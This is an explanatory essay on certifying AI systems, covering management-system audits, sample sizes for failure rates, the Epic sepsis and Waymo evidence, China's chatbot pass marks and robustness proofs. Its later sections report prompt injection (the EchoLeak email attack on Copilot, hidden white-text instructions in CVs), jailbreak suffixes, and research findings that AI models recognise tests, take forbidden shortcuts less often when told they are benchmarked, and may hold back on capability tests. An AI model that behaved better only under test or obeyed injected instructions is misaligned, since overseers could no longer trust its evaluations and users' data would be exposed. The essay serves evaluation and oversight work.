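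Under the final draft from ISO (2025), the length of the audit depends mainly on how many people are involved in the AI life cycle, with adjustments for other factors. This makes sense for checking procedures, because more people means more interviews and records. Headcount is a weaker guide to potential harm, since a provider with eight employees can rank a million applicants. However, the general rules tell certifiers to consider the risks of the client's products, so a careful certifier would add time for such a company.

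### What AI companies' certificates cover

Every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. A certified company may advertise its management system but may not imply that the certifier approved its AI. Advertisements still tend to name products, because companies define the scope of the management system by the products it supports.

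ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, publishes an unusually clear scope statement. Its certificate, which refers to a statement of applicability dated 22 August 2025, covers the management system "supporting ServiceNow AI", including agents and tools that use its own or other companies' models. The certificate applies to ServiceNow as a producer and provider of AI, so as worded it would not cover the company's own use of another firm's software to screen job applicants.

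Amazon's cloud division, AWS, took a narrower approach. It announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. The list did not include Rekognition, its service for analysing images and faces. Bedrock gives customers access to models they can build products on, so the hiring tool's provider might use it. The certificate would then cover how AWS manages Bedrock, but not how the provider uses a model to rank applicants.

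Anthropic's public statements give less detail. Anthropic (2025) announced in January that Schellman had certified its AI management system, and described policies, testing, transparency and oversight, but did not state the certificate's scope. A separate page lists the certificate among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work, and refers users of consumer products to another article. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) doesn't state the scope either. Readers have to check the certificate itself, which Anthropic offers through its Trust Center, to find out whether it covers, for example, the internal testing of unreleased models.

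OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) uses a more helpful format, a table showing which audits cover each product. The audits listed for its enterprise products concern security and privacy. The table doesn't include ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may still have that certificate, but a buyer who needs it would have to ask.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a customer's emails and files, offers a chance to compare a certificate with an incident. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Copilot called EchoLeak. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could read the email, follow the instructions and leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

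The EchoLeak flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is within the certificate's scope. Microsoft states that Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat undergo regular independent audits against ISO/IEC 42001. It announced a certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot separately. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues* reports that Copilot passed its 2026 review, after EchoLeak became public, with no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement.

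The clean result is compatible with the incident. A management system should ensure that a company receives reports of flaws, fixes them and learns from them, and Microsoft may have done all of this well. But a customer can't conclude from the certificate that no similar flaw remains. The audit report, which Microsoft keeps with the certificate on its Service Trust Portal, is more useful. A customer could read it to see whether the auditors sampled Microsoft's response to EchoLeak and checked that Microsoft had extended its tests to similar attacks.

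AWS likewise reported no findings from its first surveillance audit in November 2025. An absence of findings can mean that the company is excellent or that the audit was shallow. To tell which, a buyer needs to know how many days the auditors spent and which records they examined.

### Do certified companies perform better?

ISO/IEC 42001 was published only in December 2023, so the best evidence on outcomes comes from older management standards. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were far more likely to survive, and among the surviving companies, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment and wages. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

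The safety result is the most relevant to AI because injuries, like unfair rankings, harm people other than the customer. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so a small effect is unsurprising. The growth figures are harder to interpret. Levine and Toffel could match companies on size and industry, but a company that sought certification because it already expected to win large customers might have grown without it.

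In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied ISO 14001, an environmental standard and so one aimed at the harm itself. They compared more than 3,000 US facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others did, even after Potoski and Prakash accounted for each facility's past emissions and compliance record and used a statistical model to correct for the decision to join. This is better evidence of an effect than a simple comparison, although the correction is reliable only if its assumptions about why facilities join are right. The facilities also had to report their emissions to the government, which gave them a reason to improve that providers of hiring tools usually lack.

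An average can also hide companies that get the certificate and change little. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann, 2011) compared ISO 14001 facilities by how thoroughly they used the standard in daily work. After certification, facilities that used it thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that did not. Both groups held the same certificate, so a buyer could not use it to tell them apart.

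Certified companies can be worse than uncertified ones. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Benjamin Edelman, 2011) compared websites with and without a TRUSTe privacy seal, using safety ratings from a service that looked for spam and harmful downloads. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Edelman argues that TRUSTe checked little, so its seal was most attractive to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, whose requirements were somewhat stricter, were slightly safer than average. TRUSTe's seal mainly concerned privacy practices, so the ratings partly measured things the seal didn't cover. But the US Federal Trade Commission later found that TRUSTe had skipped its yearly rechecks in more than 1,000 cases.

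Edelman measured who obtains a certificate, whereas Potoski and Prakash tried to measure what it changes. Suppose certified hiring tools shortlist women at 0.9 times men's rate on average, and uncertified ones at 0.75. If the certified tools already had a ratio of 0.9 before their providers sought certification, the certificate changed nothing, but it still helps a buyer find a fairer tool. If the audit raised the ratio from 0.75 to 0.9, certification also helps job applicants.

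A legislator needs evidence that certification changes how providers behave. Once every provider must have a certificate, holding one no longer distinguishes the careful companies, so only changes in behaviour can justify the cost. To find out whether ISO/IEC 42001 works for hiring tools, researchers would have to collect shortlisting rates before and after certification and compare them with rates at providers that applied later or not at all. A government that phases in a mandate could make this comparison much easier by choosing at random which providers go first.

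### An audit of the Cruise robotaxi incident

*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) proposes a way to get more information out of an audit when the AI controls physical machines, such as robots and driverless cars. The method divides clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 questions. An assessor answers each one from the evidence, and 26 rules turn the answers into findings, such as conformity or a major nonconformity.

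The method's additional stage uses the same evidence again and adds four things to each finding:

1. the part of the system concerned, such as its sensors, its decision-making, its human supervisors or the company's governance;
2. five scores from 0 to 4 for how mature the practice is, including how well the company monitors and improves it;
3. the maturity that the risk calls for;
4. a recommended action.

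Surve and colleagues tried the full method on an invented robot company with a complete set of documents. The company conformed on 143 of the 159 questions (90 per cent), but only 49 of those 143 practices (34 per cent) reached their highest category for monitoring, improvement and coordination across the system. Under other reasonable definitions of that category, the share ranged from 22 to 46 per cent. A company can therefore pass most of the audit even if most of its conforming practices fall short of the highest category. The test doesn't show how common this is in real companies, because the researchers wrote the documents themselves.

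They then applied the method to a real accident from October 2023, in which another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi stopped, but then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. The remote staff couldn't intervene in time. Investigators also criticised how the company communicated about the incident and reported it.

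The public record was enough to answer 51 of the 159 questions, with 50 nonconformities and one conformity. One major nonconformity concerned the company's communication and disclosure, and another concerned the software's decision to move after a collision. An ordinary audit would give both the same grade. The additional stage assigned the first to governance, which pointed to better disclosure rules, and the second to decision-making, which pointed to tests of the control software.

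The Cruise results are not evidence that an audit would have prevented the accident. Accident reports describe failures and rarely mention routine work that went well, so a score of 50 out of 51 was almost certain. The assessors also knew what had gone wrong before they answered the questions, and nobody checked whether others would give the same answers. ISO published the standard two months after the accident, so Cruise could not have been certified to it at the time.

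A certifier can use the additional stage to decide where to test. If an audit of the hiring tool's provider found that nobody monitors results for older applicants, a laboratory with a limited budget should first test how the tool ranks them. The stage is not itself a technical test, and Surve and colleagues state that it does not examine software vulnerabilities or the behaviour of controllers.

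### What tests of the product would miss

The Cruise case also supports auditing organisations. Track tests could have shown that the car moved when it should have stayed still, but not how the company would report an accident to the authorities. A laboratory can measure how a hiring tool ranks a thousand CVs, but the rankings won't show whether the provider investigates complaints, whether an engineer who finds a problem can delay a release, or whether the sales director can override the results of the bias tests. These practices affect every later version of the tool, including those no laboratory has tested.

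An audit can also contribute to product certification. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product certifier to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence, which avoids duplicate work. A scheme for hiring tools could require both the certificate and a laboratory test with a minimum ratio. This would be better than either requirement alone, because the audit makes the provider more likely to notice if the ratio falls after the test.

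Audits also help investigators when something goes wrong. Suppose an equality body investigates in 2029 why a woman failed to get an interview in 2027. The provider may have replaced the tool a dozen times since then, so nobody can test the version that ranked her. But if the provider kept dated test reports and approvals for its auditors, investigators can see what ratio it measured, who knew about it and why they released the tool. A provider that expects someone to read these records also has a reason to be more careful when deciding whether to release a tool.

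Certifiers must keep their records on a client for the current three-year cycle plus one more. They treat these records as confidential and normally release them only with the client's consent or when the law requires it. A law that mandates audits should therefore give investigators access to the certifier's reports. It should also set how long the provider must keep its test results, since the provider could otherwise choose a short period.

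## Testing the system

An audit can confirm that the hiring tool's provider ran its bias tests, but somebody has to run the tool to find out how it ranks applicants. A laboratory can test the tool on only a limited number of CVs, while employers may submit millions. The number of CVs it tests and the way it chooses them determine how far its results apply to the rest.

### How many trials a low failure rate needs

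Suppose the tool occasionally misreads a CV and gives the applicant a score of zero. A laboratory submits n CVs, chosen at random from those employers receive, and sees no such failure. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero, because the laboratory may have been lucky.

If each CV fails independently with probability p, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually stop believing in luck when its probability falls below 5 per cent, so the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean test is the p for which

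(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a laboratory that runs 3,000 trials without a failure can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 such trials. At that rate, a product used a million times a day could still fail 100 times a day. Showing that it fails at most once a day would take 3 million trials without a failure.

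Showing that a tool's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials if the tool never fails during the test, about 47,000 if it fails once, and about 63,000 if it fails twice. A tool with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. A criterion should therefore state in advance how many more trials the laboratory runs after a failure, because otherwise the test will reject about a quarter of such tools.

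Providers can improve their chances of passing by repeating the test. A tool that fails exactly once in 10,000 uses has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If its provider may take the test ten times and submit the best result, the chance rises to 40 per cent. Certifiers should count every attempt, including those at other laboratories.

### Equal treatment in small samples

Comparisons between groups also need large samples. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool shortlists 40 of the men (20 per cent) and 32 of the women (16 per cent). The ratio is 0.80, exactly the limit in the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US federal guidelines on hiring introduced in 1978. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

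√(1/40 − 1/200 + 1/32 − 1/200) ≈ 0.215

Multiplying and dividing 0.80 by e^(1.96 × 0.215) gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.5 to 1.2. The tool may be shortlisting women at anywhere from half the men's rate to slightly above it, so passing or failing it on this evidence would be close to arbitrary.

With 2,000 applicants in each group and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 0.70 and 0.91. The laboratory could then conclude that the tool favours men, but could not tell whether the true ratio is above 0.8. If the tool's rates were 20 and 18 per cent, a ratio of 0.9, the laboratory would need about 2,400 applicants per group for the lower end of the interval to be above 0.8. If an ethnic minority makes up 2 per cent of applicants, the laboratory needs about 120,000 applications to include 2,400 from that group.

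A provider could reach such numbers by combining results from many employers, though the combined ratio might hide one occupation in which the tool treats women much worse.

Paired tests need fewer CVs than a comparison of shortlisting rates. The laboratory takes 3,000 real CVs, changes only the applicant's name from a man's to a woman's, and checks whether the tool's decision changes. Both versions describe the same career, so differences in qualifications can't affect the result. If no decision changes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for the rate of such changes. But this tests only the effect of the name, and the tool could still give lower scores for career breaks or part-time work, which are more common among women. A certifier therefore needs to compare shortlisting rates as well.

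### Test cases and real cases

All these calculations assume that the test cases are independent and that the laboratory drew them from the same distribution as the cases that arise in use, but both assumptions easily fail.

Suppose the laboratory makes 30,000 CVs by varying the names and dates in 300 templates. If the tool can read a template once, it can probably read all 100 versions, so the laboratory has run closer to 300 independent trials than 30,000. The upper bound is then about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

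Suppose the laboratory uses 30,000 different CVs, all from applicants for customer-service jobs in Ireland. A hospital in another country then buys the tool, and 5 per cent of its applicants use a CV format that didn't appear in the test. If the tool misreads one in five of those CVs, it fails for 1 per cent of the hospital's applicants, a hundred times the rate the test seemed to rule out. Testing more Irish CVs would not have revealed the problem.

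### A sepsis model in other hospitals

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Its results show how much a system's performance can differ between the developer's test sites and other places.

Researchers usually describe such a model's performance by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined later studies by outsiders, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus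 Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external studies with results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model, at its standard alert settings, detected 33 per cent of sepsis cases among admitted patients. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

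One reason for the gap may be that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model can score well by relying on those orders without giving any useful warning. A hiring tool could also score well without being useful if its test data included notes that recruiters wrote after choosing whom to interview.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases they analysed.

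| Health system | AUROC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025. But the right threshold differed so much between sites that no certifier could set a single national one. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of Michigan's cases, probably far fewer.

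On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour for patients who did not yet have a blood count, and so left out anyone who developed sepsis in that time. This is a reasonable way to test the model as Epic intends hospitals to use it, but the Michigan result therefore doesn't cover almost a third of the hospital's sepsis cases.

Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital check the model on its own patients. A certification scheme for hiring tools could include the same step. A laboratory would test the general product, and each large employer would run a shorter test on its own past applicants before relying on the tool's ranking.

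Products that already have a certificate also need studies of this kind. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) followed a CE-marked system that helps radiologists read breast X-rays in Germany. Among 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the AI and 5.7 when they did not, without calling back more women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the system, so the researchers had to correct for differences between the two groups of women, and a randomised trial would be stronger evidence. Still, the study measured how well radiologists detect cancer with the software in actual screening, which a laboratory test of the software alone could not do.

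### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, estimates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. It uses the same formula as the rule of three, treating each mile as a trial. US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

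That was the most favourable case. If the cars did have fatal accidents, measuring their death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. Testers would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have a good chance of proving that the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers. For an improvement of only 5 per cent, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when the report appeared.

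Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates much faster. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars were no worse than human drivers.

Most of the evidence since then comes from Waymo, the successor to Google's project, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes how the main comparison with human drivers grew from 7.1 million driverless miles in 2024 to 56.7 million in 2025. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) covers a study of insurance claims. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, presents its independent analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The largest figures are Waymo's own, published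 on its *Safety Impact* web page.

| Evidence | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% fewer crashes with injuries, 55% fewer that police recorded |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 92% fewer claims for injuries, 88% fewer for property damage |
| IIHS | About 50 million | 81% fewer crashes with injuries, 68% fewer that a person would report to the police |
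| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |

The results agree well on injuries, even though the researchers used different records and IIHS is independent of Waymo. They are strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people than human drivers on the same streets. The insurance study found 90 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo even when compared with drivers of the newest cars, so modern safety equipment doesn't explain the difference.

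Waymo's cars have now driven almost as far as RAND's 275 million miles, but the company says it still can't compare deaths separately. At the national rate from 2013, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, so even one death involving a Waymo car would leave the comparison undecided. The evidence is much stronger for crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo had about 3 of these, while human drivers would have had about 58.

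Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody could collect these miles before putting the cars on sale. Waymo collected them by carrying passengers. Evidence about rare and serious failures will often arrive only after a system is in use, so it is sensible for a certifier to start with a limited certificate, for a few cities or a few employers, and extend it as evidence arrives. Kalra and Paddock's report recommended pilot studies for this reason. This approach works only if companies disclose how much people use their systems. US regulators require companies to report crashes but not miles, so IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

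Averages also hide differences between places. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, and its listed cities get little snow, so the results don't show how its cars would perform on a motorway in heavy snow.

It is also unclear what the miles measure. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who notes that RAND's argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo combines miles from many software releases, arguing that recent miles dominate the total and that separating the miles by release would leave too few for each. Both points are fair, but a certifier asked to approve one release would have far fewer than 271 million miles of evidence for it.

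### Tests that search for failures

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare faults, so testers can instead choose the cases most likely to cause trouble. For example, Buscemi and colleagues' checks include fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break part of a system under realistic conditions to see whether the rest keeps working. For a hiring tool, a tester might submit scanned CVs, CVs with ten-year career gaps, or CVs that hide instructions to the ranking software in white text.

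Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. A simulator can repeat dangerous situations that a fleet would meet only once in millions of miles. But the results depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave, and in this study Waymo built the test for its own product.

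Such tests can find a fault that crash statistics miss. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo's cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing. Waymo reported no collisions, so crash statistics would count those miles as safe. The company issued a software recall in December 2025. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it.

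Testing only whether a car stops for school buses takes far fewer trials. If it stopped correctly for 300 buses in varied traffic and light, the rule of three would put its failure rate in this situation below 1 per cent. A regulator would probably want a lower rate, but 3,000 encounters are feasible on a test track or in a simulator. Waiting for 3,000 in ordinary traffic would expose children to the fault.

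A targeted search for faults cannot show how often a system fails in ordinary use or prove that it has no faults. If testers choose 500 difficult CVs and the tool misreads 50, this does not mean that it misreads 10 per cent of ordinary CVs. If it misreads none, the testers may not have thought of the kinds of CV it would misread. A certifier therefore needs a random sample to estimate the failure rate and a targeted search to find rare faults that the sample would probably miss.

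### China's pass marks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical pass marks for chatbots and other generative AI services. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The T marks it as a recommended standard, not a law, but the test is compulsory in practice for services that could shape public opinion. Binding rules from 2023 require those services to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities, and the standard supports that process. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which discussed an earlier draft, explained that the technical requirements make the 2023 rules specific.

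The standard lists 31 risks. They include discrimination by sex or age and violations of privacy, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. The provider builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
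| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

The main text of the standard sets the 90 per cent requirement, and an appendix of reference methods gives the sample sizes and the marks for refusals. For the first bank, people check one sample of answers, and keyword filters or other software check another. The standard also requires people to examine at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images, and find at least 96 per cent acceptable.

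The third bank is a good idea that other countries could copy. A chatbot could pass the first two tests by refusing everything, so the standard also measures how often it refuses legitimate questions. These must include questions about China's political system and history, which a cautious company might otherwise block completely.

The test is a coarse but usable measurement. If 900 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the true rate is probably between 88 and 92 per cent. A service with a true rate of 89 per cent would pass a test of that size about one time in six. The 90 per cent pass mark applies to test questions about risky subjects, so it doesn't mean that one ordinary answer in ten is unsafe, and it sets no limit on unsafe answers in ordinary use.

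The bigger weakness is that a single pass mark covers all 31 risks. The question bank has to include only 50 questions on sex discrimination. If it contains 2,000 questions in total, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of those 50. A service could give a discriminatory answer to all 25, lose 2.5 percentage points, and still pass. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this, but the test would need more questions per risk to be reliable.

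The provider also writes the questions. The standard sets the number of questions but not their difficulty, so two services that score 93 per cent may have taken very different tests. The authorities and outside evaluators can use the same methods, and a certificate would be worth much more if they also used their own unpublished questions.

China's test shows that a government can write numerical criteria for generative AI, but not that they are the right ones. People who object to political censorship will not want a model to score well on all 31 risks.

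### What a mathematical proof covers

A mathematical robustness certificate is a proof that small changes to an input, up to a set distance, can't change a model's answer. It covers every case within that distance, whereas sampling always leaves some cases untested.

The best-known method for large models is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). For a picture, it works like this:

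1. Make many copies of the picture, for example 100,000, and add random noise to each.
2. Run the model on every copy and take the most common answer.
3. Calculate a lower limit, p, for the share of noisy copies that get this answer.
4. If p is above one half, the most common answer cannot change within a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

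With noise of 0.25 and p at 99 per cent, the distance is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The proof applies to the majority vote, so the operator has to use the vote and run the model many times for each input. Because p is estimated from a sample, the certificate has a stated chance of being wrong, typically 0.1 per cent.

The method uses only the model's outputs, so it works on models of almost any size. Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49 per cent of test pictures within a distance of 0.5, using a network with about 25 million parameters. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent using two models with more than 800 million parameters in total. Other methods follow the calculation through every layer and prove properties of the model itself, but the computation they need grows so quickly that researchers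 have mostly used them on much smaller networks.

A distance of 0.5, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each colour value by about a third of one step on a scale of 0 to 255. A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels that shifts every colour value it covers by half the scale is at a distance of about 43. The certificate therefore protects against faint, carefully calculated noise but not against a sticker on a road sign.

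Distance is even harder to define for text, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Researchers can still prove results for narrow kinds of change. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) considers attackers who add nonsense to the end of a harmful request. Its method deletes the last words one at a time and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the filter recognises the original request as harmful, the method will also catch that request with any added ending up to a chosen length. The proof doesn't cover rephrased requests, or requests that the filter misses in their original form.

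For the hiring tool, a proof might show that changing an applicant's experience by one month can't move the score by more than a point. That would be useful, because applicants shouldn't lose an interview over a rounding error. But it wouldn't show that the tool is fair, since a tool that gives every woman a score of zero would be just as stable.

### Models without a fixed use

A hiring tool handles CVs for certain jobs in certain countries, so a laboratory can test it on a sample of them and a certificate can state which cases it covers. The uses of a general-purpose language model cannot be defined this way. One person might ask it to correct a contract, explain a rash and write software in one afternoon, and next month others will use it for tasks its developer never considered. The rule of three still applies to any set of prompts a laboratory chooses, but nobody can show that the set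 resembles future use.

A developer could let a certifier draw random conversations from its records, with protection for users' privacy. The certifier could then get a good estimate of how often the model gave harmful answers last month. This estimate would not cover new uses. The certifier would also learn little from an overall rate about rare kinds of conversation, such as those with people in a mental-health crisis, and would have to sample these separately.

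Deliberate misuse violates the assumption that trials are random, because attackers choose their prompts. Suppose one prompt in a million gets a model to explain how to make a weapon. A laboratory that tries 30,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and publish it for others.

A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability may still have that ability. If a model completes a simulated cyberattack, the laboratory knows that it can. If the model fails, it might have succeeded with better instructions or more computing time, or it may have recognised the test and held back. A failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability if the laboratory reports how hard it tried to get the model to succeed, including the time its experts spent and the tools they gave the model.

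Certifiers can therefore support much stronger conclusions about a product built for one purpose than about the model inside it. A certificate for the model could list each harm the laboratory tested for, the number and source of the prompts, and the result with its margin of error. The hiring tool's provider could use that list to decide what to check itself, but would still have to test the finished tool on CVs like those its customers receive.

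## Systems that recognise tests, and the access certifiers need

A laboratory test result applies to ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way in both settings. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could distinguish an emissions test from normal driving, and some AI models can now recognise when they are probably being tested.

### How Volkswagen's cars passed

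US engineers test a car's exhaust on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. In its notice of violation of September 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency explained that Volkswagen's software recognised this test by tracking the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. If these matched the official procedure, the emissions controls ran at full strength. Otherwise the software weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

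Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy without looking for fraud. The non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation had commissioned them to measure emissions from diesel cars in normal driving, using portable instruments attached to the exhaust pipe. In their 2014 results, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed when California's air regulator tested them on rollers.

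Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. The regulator tested the updated cars and again found high emissions on the road. The regulator's engineers then altered the laboratory test to repeat one phase of the standard cycle, and emissions climbed as the test went on. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models.

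The cars would have passed the standard test however many times it was repeated. Measuring them in ordinary use exposed the cheating, and so did changing the test so that the software no longer recognised it. Both methods suit a hiring tool. If a provider gave accounts registered to laboratories a fairer version of the ranking, an unannounced test would reveal the difference, as would comparing the laboratories' rankings with those that employers had received.

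Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised emissions tests. A large language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training text includes descriptions of AI tests and because test scenarios often look artificial. A certifier therefore can't rule out the problem by establishing that the developer is honest.

### What recent models do when they suspect a test

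Researchers call a model's recognition that it is probably being tested "evaluation awareness". On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its pre-release testing. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* by 凤凰网科技 (2026).

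The 96 per cent figure is evidence that, in that test, Mythos 5.2 almost always raises the possibility that it is being tested. It doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being tested, or whether it then acted differently. The figure also needs to be compared with the rate in real work. If the model suspected a test just as often when a paying customer gave it a task, its suspicion would not distinguish tests from real use, and the test results would be better evidence than the figure suggests.

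Models can also recognise a test without saying so in their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. A certifier therefore learns rather little from finding no suspicion of a test in a model's written reasoning.

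Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they recognise tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how an investigator with tools for reading internal states reviews each test transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the recognition was connected to a concrete choice the model made. This was the case for 43 per cent of transcripts from Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent from Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about the size or direction of the changes in those choices, which a certifier needs to know.

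peralice (2026) measured such a change in a small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the instructions began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 per cent without it, 53 per cent with it). peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work, and calls the findings tentative. Both conditions were artificial, so neither rate is an estimate for ordinary use. But a certifier who didn't label the test would have reported a rate for Fable 5.2 almost five times as high as one who did.

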